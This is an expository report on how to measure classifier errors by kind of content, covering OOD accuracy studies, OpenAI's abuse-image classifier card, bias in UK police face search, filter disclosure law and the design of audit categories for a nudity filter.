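Miller and colleagues' lines do not follow the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal. So even if a model's accuracy on the original data perfectly predicts its accuracy on the new data, the two can be very different. Here are invented false positive rates for four nudity filters.

| Filter | Overall | Newborn photos | Food photos |
|---|---|---|---|
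| A | 0.40% | 4.0% | 0.52% |
| B | 0.45% | 4.5% | 0.47% |
| C | 0.50% | 5.0% | 0.46% |
| D | 0.55% | 5.5% | 0.43% |

The filters' error rates on newborn photos are perfectly correlated with their overall error rates, even though each is ten times as high. On food photos, each filter's error rate is within 0.12 percentage points of its overall rate, but the filters with lower overall rates have higher rates on these photos.

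With real classifiers the multiple is unlikely to be the same for every model. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory in which the features of each class follow a bell curve, and the new data change the distance between the classes and the spread within them. In that theory,

probit(new accuracy) ≈ *s* × probit(original accuracy)

where *s* is the same for every model. They ran a simulation with *s* = 0.7. At that value, a model with 97.7% accuracy on the original data has 91.9% on the new data, so its error rate rises from 2.3% to 8.1%, or about three and a half times. A better model with 99.865% accuracy has 98.2% on the new data. Its error rate rises from 0.135% to 1.8%, or about thirteen times. The better model is still ahead, but its original figure is the more misleading of the two.

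Someone who knows the line can also use it to predict a model's level of accuracy in the category. But drawing the line requires first measuring the accuracy of several models in that category.

### Where the line bends

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets, typically with 90% of the training items from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. When they plotted each model's accuracy on one group against its accuracy on the other, the points fell close to a single curve, which they call a "moon shape".

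The curve mattered more when the training data contained a spurious correlation, a clue that goes with the right answer in most of the data without being the reason for it. Three datasets had no such clue, and their minority was merely rare. Their curve became a straight line on probit axes, and models with higher overall accuracy tended to do better on the minority too. The other three had a spurious correlation. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The minority was outdoor cats and indoor dogs, for which the background gives the wrong answer. In these three datasets, the relation stayed curved even on probit axes, and along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

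Liang and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut while keeping the number of training images, the classes and the group sizes fixed. The line curved more as the shortcut got stronger.

A classifier can improve overall despite such losses. If 90% of examples are in the majority group and 10% in the minority, a model that gains 2 points of accuracy on the majority and loses 10 on the minority is 0.8 points better overall. Bare skin could be such a shortcut for a nudity filter. If most harmless training photos show clothed people or no people, a filter that relies more on skin may improve overall while getting worse on beach scenes and newborns.

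*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect fake news using a widely used collection of articles. On familiar topics, its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was practically perfect. On topics absent from its training data, its mean score over five training runs was 0.861, and even its best run (0.923) scored below a simple linear model's 0.948. The paper attributes this to DistilBERT having learned to recognise where articles came from more sharply than the linear model had, a shortcut that stopped working on the new topics.

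*ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar divide when it tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The methods failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations but did much better on PACS, a collection of pictures of seven kinds of object in different artistic styles. For each kind of object, the benchmark measured the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders of the models, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over five methods, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the kind of object. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the relation between the two accuracies negative.

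The result also depends on which models a researcher compares. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the Camelyon17 tissue images to test ten copies of one network that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each copy for between one and ten rounds. Within nearly every copy, the versions that did better at the original hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they compared only the versions with ten rounds of training across all ten copies. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. The reversal on Camelyon17 appeared among closely related models, and a vendor compares such models when deciding which version of a filter to release.

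### Searching for reversals

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a rising line can be the product of pooling. Their method, OODSelect, looks inside the new data for items on which the order of the models reverses. Slice discovery, by contrast, looks for items on which a particular classifier does badly. OODSelect works as follows:

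1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the original data and measure their accuracy on unused items from it.
2. Run every model on every item in the new data, and record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Choose a subset size *S*, and search for the *S* items on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the original data.
4. Calculate the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

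There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each item a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation + *λ* × (*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)²

where the second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. For each set of new data, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, their cut-off for a reversal. The first pair of figures are ordinary correlations calculated on probit accuracies, and the second pair are correlations based only on the order of the models.

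| New data | Subset (share of items) | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, all items | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photos | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
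| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photos | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

(For the chest X-ray subset, the paper gives −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another.)

For a buyer, the rank correlations matter more. An ordinary correlation can be high mainly because a few poor models do badly everywhere, which doesn't help anyone choose between good ones. The rank correlation is as low as 0.48 for one hospital, even on all items. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold for rank correlations, which is true of most of the datasets, but the rank correlation in the subset is still positive for hospital 5 and the sketches.

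Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75 percent figure is too high, because with a correlation of −0.46 the best model could easily rank in the middle. But among 40,000 of the X-rays (56%), the rank correlation was −0.98, so the order of the models was almost exactly reversed.

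### Whether the search proves too much

A search through 71,433 X-rays can surely find some that good models happen to get wrong. Kaplun and colleagues had already assembled 1,000 images on which accuracy fell by nearly 20% as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20%. The existence of such a subset is therefore weak evidence about any particular kind of content, and its size and stability are more informative.

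To test whether the reversal was stable, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to search for subsets, 20% to choose the search's settings and the last 20% to calculate the final correlations. The reversal persisted in the last group, so it was not just an accident of the models used in the search. They also searched with some families of network and tested on others, which changed the strength of the correlation for chest X-rays but left it negative. Random subsets, except some very small ones, had strongly positive correlations, much like the full data. Subsets of different sizes, each from a separate search, overlapped more than chance would predict.

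Another check, meant to rule out the possibility that the search merely collects difficult or mislabeled items, is less convincing. The correlation on the items that most models got wrong was usually near zero. For many of the smaller subsets it was exactly zero, probably because no model got any of the items right, which left no variation to correlate. For hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest images and 0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the reversal there.

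A larger gap is that they held out models but not items. They report the correlation on the same X-rays that the search picked, so the result does not establish that the reversal would appear in new patients. To test that, someone would have to describe the subset, collect new items that fit the description and run the models again. The descriptions are not yet good enough for this. Salaudeen and colleagues report that better models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. But that label was only slightly more common among the selected X-rays (68%) than among all of them (61%). When they asked AI models to describe what set the selected everyday photos apart, one answer was "x-ray or radiographic". They call these descriptions inconsistent.

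The reversals also depended on the kind of model. Salaudeen and colleagues tested ready-made vision-language models that they had not themselves trained on the original data, and these kept a positive correlation on the selected items, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of data may have been equally new to these models or, since many of the datasets are public, equally familiar.

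The work on shortcuts is the more useful guide for nudity filters, because Liang and colleagues named their groups in advance. It gives a reason to doubt that the classifier with the lower overall error rate is also better on newborns and beach scenes, where skin is a misleading clue, and less reason to doubt it on landscapes.

### Accuracy and false positives

Most of these comparisons use accuracy, which combines false positives with missed targets. Comparing false positive rates alone can be misleading, because two vendors may sell the same model with different thresholds. The product with the higher threshold flags less, so its false positive rate will be at least as low on every kind of content. A buyer who wants to know which filter is better at telling babies from pornography should set both to the same recall before comparing their false positive rates on baby photos.

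## What deployed systems show, and what their operators publish

A buyer can compare two filters at the same recall only if both vendors publish their figures. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) criticized vendors of classifiers for child sexual abuse material for publishing almost none. A model card is a short document that describes a machine-learning model's intended use, performance and limitations. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed the format in 2019, and most of the AI industry now uses it. Fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for detecting abuse images that no one has catalogued, and safety teams typically cannot find out even which method a given classifier uses.

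How a classifier is built affects which images it gets wrong. Some developers train on confirmed abuse images. Others avoid these images, which are illegal to possess in most cases, and combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. François and colleagues point out that the combined system can miss an abuse image if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. It should also have trouble with a photo of a baby in the bath, which it would wrongly flag even if both parts correctly detected nudity and a young child.

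### OpenAI's model card for abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a new classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026). ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for this kind of classifier. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from NCMEC, using restricted data from past cases.

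Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report the card's results by race in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups.

An overall recall figure could easily hide this. If every test image had one race tag, overall recall would be between 83% and 89% with 5% of images tagged "Black", and between about 80% and 85% with 20%. A platform that relied on this average would expect to miss between 11 and 20 of every 100 images, but would miss 39 of every 100 showing Black children.

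The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest sample that can produce a rate of 61.3% is 31 images (19 out of 31), and even that gives a 95% range of roughly 44% to 76%, well below 84.5%. This calculation treats the images as independent, but a classifier will often catch or miss several images from one case together.

The cause is less clear. The tags describe the child, but the classifier responds to the whole picture. If images with one tag were more often dark or blurred, picture quality would explain part of the gap between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that a classifier trained on other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, would probably perform quite differently.

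The card covers photographs and AI-made images. According to ROOST, the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The result for the youngest children concerns missed abuse, so it doesn't show how often the classifier flags harmless baby photos. The card has a section on demographic performance, but no section heading mentions harmless look-alikes such as bath photos.

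ROOST, which makes free safety software, connected the classifier to its own moderation tool at launch, and ROOST's president, Camille François, is one of Rodriguez's co-authors. So neither of these favourable reviews is fully independent. But the reviewers are right that the card makes a weakness visible. Other developers publish no such cards, so no one can tell whether their classifiers have a smaller or larger gap.

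### Why partners confirmed different shares of flags

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from three of the companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which hosts AI image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

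These figures measure different things. The 72% is the precision only of flags above a high threshold. The one-in-four figure also depends on when invideo AI bans people, so the precision could be higher. SafetyKit's 90% is the recall for one kind of target and doesn't measure false flags.

Even if fal and invideo AI had both measured precision at the same threshold, they could have got 72% and 25% from a classifier that made errors at the same rates on both platforms. The formula for precision can be rewritten as

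precision / (1 − precision) = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*r* / *f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The left side is 2.57 for a precision of 72% and 0.33 for 25%. With the same *r* and *f*, the whole difference would disappear if abuse images were about eight times as common, relative to harmless ones, at fal as at invideo AI.

Precision also depends on the threshold and the mix of harmless images. A hypothetical classifier, for example, has two thresholds. The strict one catches 60% of targets and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless images, while the loose one catches 90% and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. On the platform with many baby photos, both false positive rates are five times as high.

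| Where the classifier runs | Precision, strict threshold | Precision, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it targets | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| Platform with 1 target per 1,000 images | 86% | 47% |
| The same, but with many baby photos | 55% | 15% |
| Platform with 1 target per 10,000 images | 38% | 8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these eight figures. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A platform that wants to know how many reviewers to hire has to measure precision on its own uploads.

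OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. By its estimate, switching to the new one would cut the number of flags by 48%, with little change in how many abusive images OpenAI found. If so, at most about 52% of the existing tool's flags were correct, because the new classifier would find about as many abusive images with only 52% as many flags.

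*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that OpenAI was running Thorn's classifier on uploads in September 2025. If Thorn's classifier was the existing tool, its precision at OpenAI was far below the 99% that the European Commission reports for it. Both figures could be correct, because the thresholds and the mix of content may have differed.

The drop in flags does not show who benefited. If half of the old tool's false flags were bath photos and half were pictures of young-looking adults, the new classifier could have achieved the whole reduction by no longer flagging the pictures of adults.

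### False matches in police face search

In 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5, which police were already using to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face (NPL, 2025). The database holds more than 19 million custody photos, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

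NPL measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return someone else when the person is not in the database. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, quotes these rates for one of the lower threshold settings:

| People searched for | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
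| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people. If 85% of searches were for white people, 8% for Asian people and 7% for Black people, the overall rate would be about 0.74%, which is 18 times the rate for white people and less than a seventh of the rate for Black people. Searches for white people would produce under 5% of the false matches.

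The 5.5% rate for Black people is an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so an auditor who broke the results down only by race would have overstated the problem for Black men and understated it for Black women. The average also depends on how many of the people are women. In the test, about 54% of the Black people must have been women. If women make up only 15% of the Black people that police search for, the rate for Black people in use would be about 1.8%, even though the software's rates for Black men and Black women are the same as in the test.

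The rates also depend on the setting, and police have reasons to prefer a loose one. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Officers notice when a search returns no suspects, but they are less likely to notice that the false matches fall mostly on one group, because each officer sees only a few searches.

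In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the data-protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, even though it regularly engaged with the Home Office and police bodies.

NPL's figures are for old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says version 5.5 dates from 2020 and Cognitec has since reached version 5.9. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. The strength of that assurance depends on the size of the test and the setting used. If 1,000 searches for each group produced no false matches, there would be no significant difference between groups. But the true rate for any one group could still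 be as high as 0.3%, more than seven times the old software's rate for white people.

### A safety filter with no figures by field

AI companies also filter what people ask of their models and what the models produce. A filter for dangerous biology will probably make most of its false positives on biologists' work, because an ordinary diagram of a toxin or a virus resembles the content the filter is meant to block. Measuring this burden requires knowing the share of harmless biology requests that the filter blocks.

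OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image generator's filters in some detail but gives no such figure. One filter checks the request and another the image. To test them, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones. It used an automated grader to label which of the resulting images broke the rules, then counted how many of those the filters caught. The generator has an instant mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons before producing an image.

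| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Of these, caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by either filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| "Safe output", as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed 3.9% of the forbidden images in instant mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. The "safe output" figures in the last row are still close because thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images to begin with. OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the forbidden images that remain may be harder to recognise, or of different kinds. The card combines all kinds of forbidden image, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the filters are much worse on violence than on sex.

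"Safe output" also leaves out false positives. It counts an image as safe if the grader found it harmless or a filter blocked it. A harmless image that the filter blocked therefore counts as a success, and a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

For biology, OpenAI built a test set of 772 images in the risk category. It reports that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text filters, but gives neither number. To calculate precision, OpenAI must also have used harmless images, but the card doesn't show how many or whether they included textbook diagrams, which would be the hardest test. The card has no figures for security researchers either, since OpenAI found no evidence of a meaningful cybersecurity risk from an image model.

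In a hypothetical example, users make a million harmless images, including 10,000 biology diagrams, and a filter wrongly blocks 2,000 of the million. Its overall error rate on harmless images is 0.2%. If 1,500 of the blocked images are biology diagrams, the filter blocks 15% of the biology diagrams and about 0.05% of the other images. A teacher who makes 40 biology diagrams a week would lose about six of them, while most users would rarely have an image blocked.

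Repeated false flags could contribute to an account suspension, because OpenAI uses the filter's results as one signal of ongoing misuse and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. Human reviewers are involved and could recognise that a teacher's work is legitimate. But false flags on one person's diagrams would cluster, like false matches on one family's baby photos, and that clustering can't be predicted from the overall rate.

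### What operating records leave out

An operator's records cover real traffic, but they contain little about the targets its classifier missed, which limits their use for measuring error rates by category. OpenAI states that its internal experts review possible abuse only when a classifier flags it. A missed image therefore goes unreviewed unless someone finds it another way, such as through a user's complaint or a police investigation.

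Suppose users upload 800 photographs and 200 drawings of abuse, and the classifier catches 90% of the photographs and half of the drawings. Reviewers then see 720 photographs and 100 drawings. Drawings make up 12% of the abuse images in their records, but 20% of those uploaded. Reviewers cannot tell from these records that the classifier misses half of the drawings.

A test set built from those 820 confirmed images will underrepresent drawings and include only those that the old classifier could recognise. A new classifier that resembles the old one would then appear to catch nearly everything. Data from past abuse cases may have this defect to some degree. ROOST cautions that figures from NCMEC and other hotlines reflect what people detect and report, not how much abuse there is. Hotlines also receive reports that don't depend on classifiers, which reduces the problem without removing it.

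When the target is rare, reviewing a random sample of unflagged items is an impractical way to find what a classifier missed. Microsoft reported to the European Commission a rate of about one abuse item in 370,000 for 2024. At that rate, reviewers who looked at a million randomly chosen private images would find fewer than three abuse items, even if the classifier had missed them all. The usual alternative is to test with known abuse images, but US law forbids companies to possess them, and OpenAI complains that it may not even use simulated ones to test its models.

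False positives are easier to study because reviewers see the flagged items and can sort the mistakes by subject. An operator may learn that 60% of its false flags are baby photos. To calculate the false positive rate for baby photos, the operator also needs the number of harmless baby photos among all uploads, which review records don't contain. It could estimate that number from a random sample of uploads. A few thousand pictures might be enough, because baby photos are far more common than abuse images, but a person or another classifier would have to label them.

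Appeals reveal even less than reviews. For an item to count towards Meta's error ratio of 0.12%, Meta must have removed it wrongly, the owner must have appealed, and Meta must have reversed its decision. The measured rate is therefore

measured error = wrongly removed × appealed × reversed

where each term is a share of the one before. If Meta had wrongly removed 2% of the items it acted on, a tenth of those owners had appealed and 60% of the appeals had succeeded, the result would be exactly 0.12%. It would also be 0.12% if only 0.12% of the removals were wrong and every owner appealed successfully. The figure can't distinguish between these cases, which differ by a factor of about 17. It can also err in the other direction, if Meta restores items that really did break the rules.

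Sorting successful appeals by category would introduce a further distortion, because some people appeal more readily than others. Suppose 5% of removals are wrong for artists' nudes and for parents' bath photos, and 60% of appeals against wrong removals succeed. If 40% of the artists affected appeal, their measured error rate is 1.2%. If only 5% of the parents affected appeal, because an accusation of child abuse frightens them, their measured rate is 0.15%. The measured rate for art would then be eight times the rate for bath photos, even though the true rates are equal.

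### What disclosure law requires

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required all online services except small ones to publish regular reports on their content moderation. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation tools. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break the accuracy indicators down by each official EU language.

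Breaking down figures by language is useful for text, because it reveals when a platform moderates well in English but badly in Maltese, which an average could conceal. The same breakdown is nearly useless for a nudity filter, because whether a photo contains nudity doesn't depend on the user's language. The figures for Maltese and English users could be identical even if the filter blurred every photo of a newborn from both groups.

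The Act requires services to report how many items they act on, sorted by type of illegal content or rule violation. These figures are counts of actions, not error rates, and the categories describe the suspected violation rather than what the item actually shows. If a platform wrongly removes a baby's bath photo as child abuse material or nudity, it counts the photo in that category. The Act requires no separate error rate for baby photos, paintings or medical pictures.

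The Digital Services Act does not define the accuracy indicators. The European Commission issued standard report templates in 2024, and services had to start collecting data for them in July 2025. A common format makes reports easier to compare, but two platforms' figures can still measure different things if one counts errors found by review and the other counts errors found through appeals.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest documentation duties to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as police face search, but not content moderation. Developers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties, but these do not include reporting the share of harmless requests that a safety filter blocks in each field. François and colleagues write that the Act is turning transparency like that of model cards into law, which overstates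 its effect on most of the classifiers in question.

Developers of high-risk systems must tell their customers what accuracy to expect and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A developer would have to disclose a known failure on dim pictures, but might have nothing to disclose if it had never tested them. Developers give the full technical documentation to the authorities on request, not to the public. Under the Act, these duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

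Neither law therefore requires a public error rate for each kind of harmless content. François and colleagues propose a voluntary system that would go further. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a secure test set, and developers would submit their classifiers without seeing the images. The body would return results by content type, demographic group and origin, in a standard format for model cards. This would solve the legal problem of testing on abuse images. To measure false positives on family photos, the body would also need a large collection of harmless family photos. These are legal to hold, but few parents would want to hand them over.

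## Choosing the categories, and finding those nobody listed

An auditor who has persuaded a few hundred families to lend their photos still has to decide how to divide the photos into categories. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that reporting results separately for different groups of people is simple in principle, but that the evaluator's choices affect the results and need documenting. The same is true for kinds of content. In the nudity filter's table, the false positive rate is 12% for newborn photos and 1.2% for beach scenes. An auditor who merged the two categories would report 3.4% and hide the high rate for newborn photos. One who split the newborn photos into forty small groups would probably find a group with a rate above 20% by chance alone. The best protection against both problems is to write the list of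 categories before seeing which photos the filter flagged.

### Starting from the harm

The list of categories should start with the people whom each kind of error would hurt. A false flag hurts the owner of the photo, mildly if the phone blurs it and severely if someone reports it to the police. A miss hurts the child who receives an explicit picture, so the list should also include kinds of explicit picture, such as phone selfies and drawings. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which connects measures used in AI ethics evaluations to hazards and harms, cites a definition of quality-of-service harm that covers groups "along social categories". Those categories rarely include new parents or people with skin diseases, so the auditor has to ask what such people photograph, which adds newborns, baths and rashes to the list.

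One way to find the next group, benign look-alikes, is to list the target's visual features and look for harmless things that share each one. Babies, swimmers and wrestlers show bare skin, a picture of a rash may be a close-up of a body, and statues and life drawings have similar poses. The search should include objects and animals, since one of the filters that Leu and colleagues audited flagged sausages and doughnuts.

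Some categories are rare overall but common in one person's collection. Suppose the corpus consists of 200 photo libraries of equal size. Ten of them belong to families with a new baby, and half the photos in those ten show newborns. Newborns then make up 2.5% of the corpus, so a rule that dropped every category below 5% would drop them. Ranking categories by their highest share in any one library is better than ranking them by their share of the whole corpus.

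A model sometimes performs worse on cases with two attributes than on cases with either alone. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, examined a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Its AUC was 0.986 overall, 0.91 for patients with sepsis and 0.89 for patients with acute respiratory failure, but 0.83 for patients with both. Their method found 13 groups on which the model performed poorly, nine of them defined by more than one attribute. Not all nine combinations were informative. For example, adding "no bronchitis" to respiratory failure left the AUC at 0.89.

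Crossing every attribute with every other produces far too many groups. An exhaustive search of the same hospital data covered 34,716 groups defined by at most two features and marked 748 as weak. Auditors should cross attributes only for a reason they can write down. For the nudity filter, they could test newborns on beds in dim light, because the bed and the light may both make the picture look more like the target, but they would have no such reason to group newborn photos by day of the week.

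The categories used in American regulation of medical imaging can help reveal gaps in a list. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, developers divide their results by patient, by how the image was taken, by how the disease appears, and by combinations of these. A list for a photo library that names only subjects would leave out how the image was made, such as with flash, in dim light or as a screenshot.

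### Inclusion rules for the photo library

Each category needs a written rule that two strangers would apply the same way, and at least one borderline case with a ruling. Here is a possible set for the nudity filter.

| Category | Include the photo if | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | A baby who looks younger than three months fills at least a tenth of the frame, clothed or not | Print of an ultrasound scan: leave out, and count as medical |
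| Bath time | A child is in a bath, basin, shower or paddling pool, or is drying off after one | Child in a towel up to the chin: include, because the rule doesn't require bare skin |
| Beach | Sand or a shoreline is visible, with at least one person in swimwear | Empty beach at sunset: leave out, and count as landscape |
| Medical pictures | The main subject is a rash, wound or other symptom, or a clinical image such as a scan | Grazed knee photographed for a grandparent: include, because the purpose isn't visible in the picture |
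| Art | A painting, drawing or sculpture of a person fills at least half the frame | Tourist beside a nude statue: leave out unless the statue fills half the frame |
| Burst shots | The same phone took at least three photos within two seconds | Two nearly identical photos taken a minute apart: leave out |

The rulings affect the measured rates. If 4,000 of the 10,000 beach scenes in the earlier table showed empty beaches, and the filter flagged none of those, the rule above would remove them and raise the beach rate from 1.2% to 2%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the rule to tell which one applies to a holiday album.

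A blocked nude painting is a false positive only if the filter is supposed to let it through, so the auditor has to define what the filter should block before labelling anything.

The categories also overlap. A photo of a newborn in a basin fits two of them, and a burst of photos can show any subject, so it may fit other categories too. The simplest solution is to give each photo every label that fits and report an error rate for each label. To check that the weighted average of the category rates equals the overall rate, the auditor must also assign each photo one main category, so that each photo is counted only once.

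Two people should separately label the same few hundred photos without knowing which ones the filter flagged. A labeller who knows that the filter flagged a doubtful picture may be more likely to call it a bath photo, which would raise the measured rate for baths. Where the two labellers disagree, the rule probably needs rewording.

### Albums

The photos in an album share people, lighting and places, so false flags may cluster in a few albums. Suppose a test has 100 albums of 100 harmless photos each, and the filter wrongly flags 50 of the 10,000 photos. If the errors fall at random, about 39 albums contain at least one, and almost none contain more than three. If they all fall on two albums of babies in dim bathrooms, two families have a quarter of their photos blurred and the other 98 see no errors. The overall error rate is 0.5% in both cases, so an auditor should also report how many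 albums contain any false flag and how many have more than, for example, a tenth of their photos flagged.

Albums need an inclusion rule too, such as grouping all the photos taken at one event. A shared wedding album with pictures from ten guests' phones is a borderline case, but it should count as one album because the guests photographed the same people in the same room.

An auditor who splits the photos into one half for finding patterns and another for confirming them should keep each album in a single half. Otherwise the same baby on the same blanket appears in both, and the second half confirms little. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) by dividing their skin-lesion pictures by patient.

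### How slice discovery works

No list is complete, and hidden stratification can leave a weak category without any label. Slice discovery looks for such categories in four steps:

1. Represent each item as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar vectors.
2. Cluster the items by their vectors and by the classifier's errors, so that each cluster contains items that are alike and that the classifier treats alike.
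3. Describe in words what the items in each cluster share.
4. Collect fresh items that fit the description, and measure the error rate on those.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated the first three steps. Their vectors came from models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures with captions and represent pictures and phrases in the same space. To form the clusters, Domino searches for the arrangement that makes the data most probable. The probability of each item is

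Σⱼ P(cluster *j*) × P(vector | *j*) × P(true label | *j*)^*γ* × P(prediction | *j*)^*γ*

where *γ* sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the picture's appearance. When *γ* is zero, errors play no part. When it is very large, the clusters separate errors from correct results cleanly, but the pictures in a cluster may have little in common. To describe a cluster, Domino averages its vectors, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector fits the remainder best.

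Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known weak group. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When a model relied on a misleading clue, simply sorting items by true label and prediction worked better than Domino. They warned that such tools could create a false sense of security, and that developers still need ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative data. An auditor who ran Domino and found nothing could easily have missed a weak group.

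### Medical images

In their 2025 study, Bissoto and colleagues applied a simplified version of Domino to chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. They left the true labels out of the clustering so that a hospital could sort new images before anyone had diagnosed them. They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. As a check, they drew two kinds of artificial mark on X-rays, mostly those of diseased patients, and the method recovered the resulting groups without any information about the marks.

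On real X-rays it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. In one group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant skin lesions, accuracy was only 5%, so the model must have called at least 94% of the harmless lesions malignant. But the clustering used the model's predictions, with a larger *γ* than for the X-rays, so these lesions may have little in common except that the model called them malignant, as with the worst group in the 2026 X-ray study.

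In the 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues described each group by comparing how often every recorded attribute occurred inside and outside it. Several groups remained partly or wholly "unknown". The descriptions they did find are less useful than they look. The model caught only 10% of the enlarged hearts in a group marked by high body-mass index and male patients, and 17% in a group of older patients from a second run. The paper suggests that hospitals could flag patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. But the same paper reports that the model caught 47% of enlarged hearts among patients with a body-mass index above 40, and 45% among patients over 60, against 47% overall. High weight and old age are common in the two weak groups, but they don't identify the patients whom the model fails. (The paper gives no separate rate for heavy men.)

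### Whether people understand the clusters

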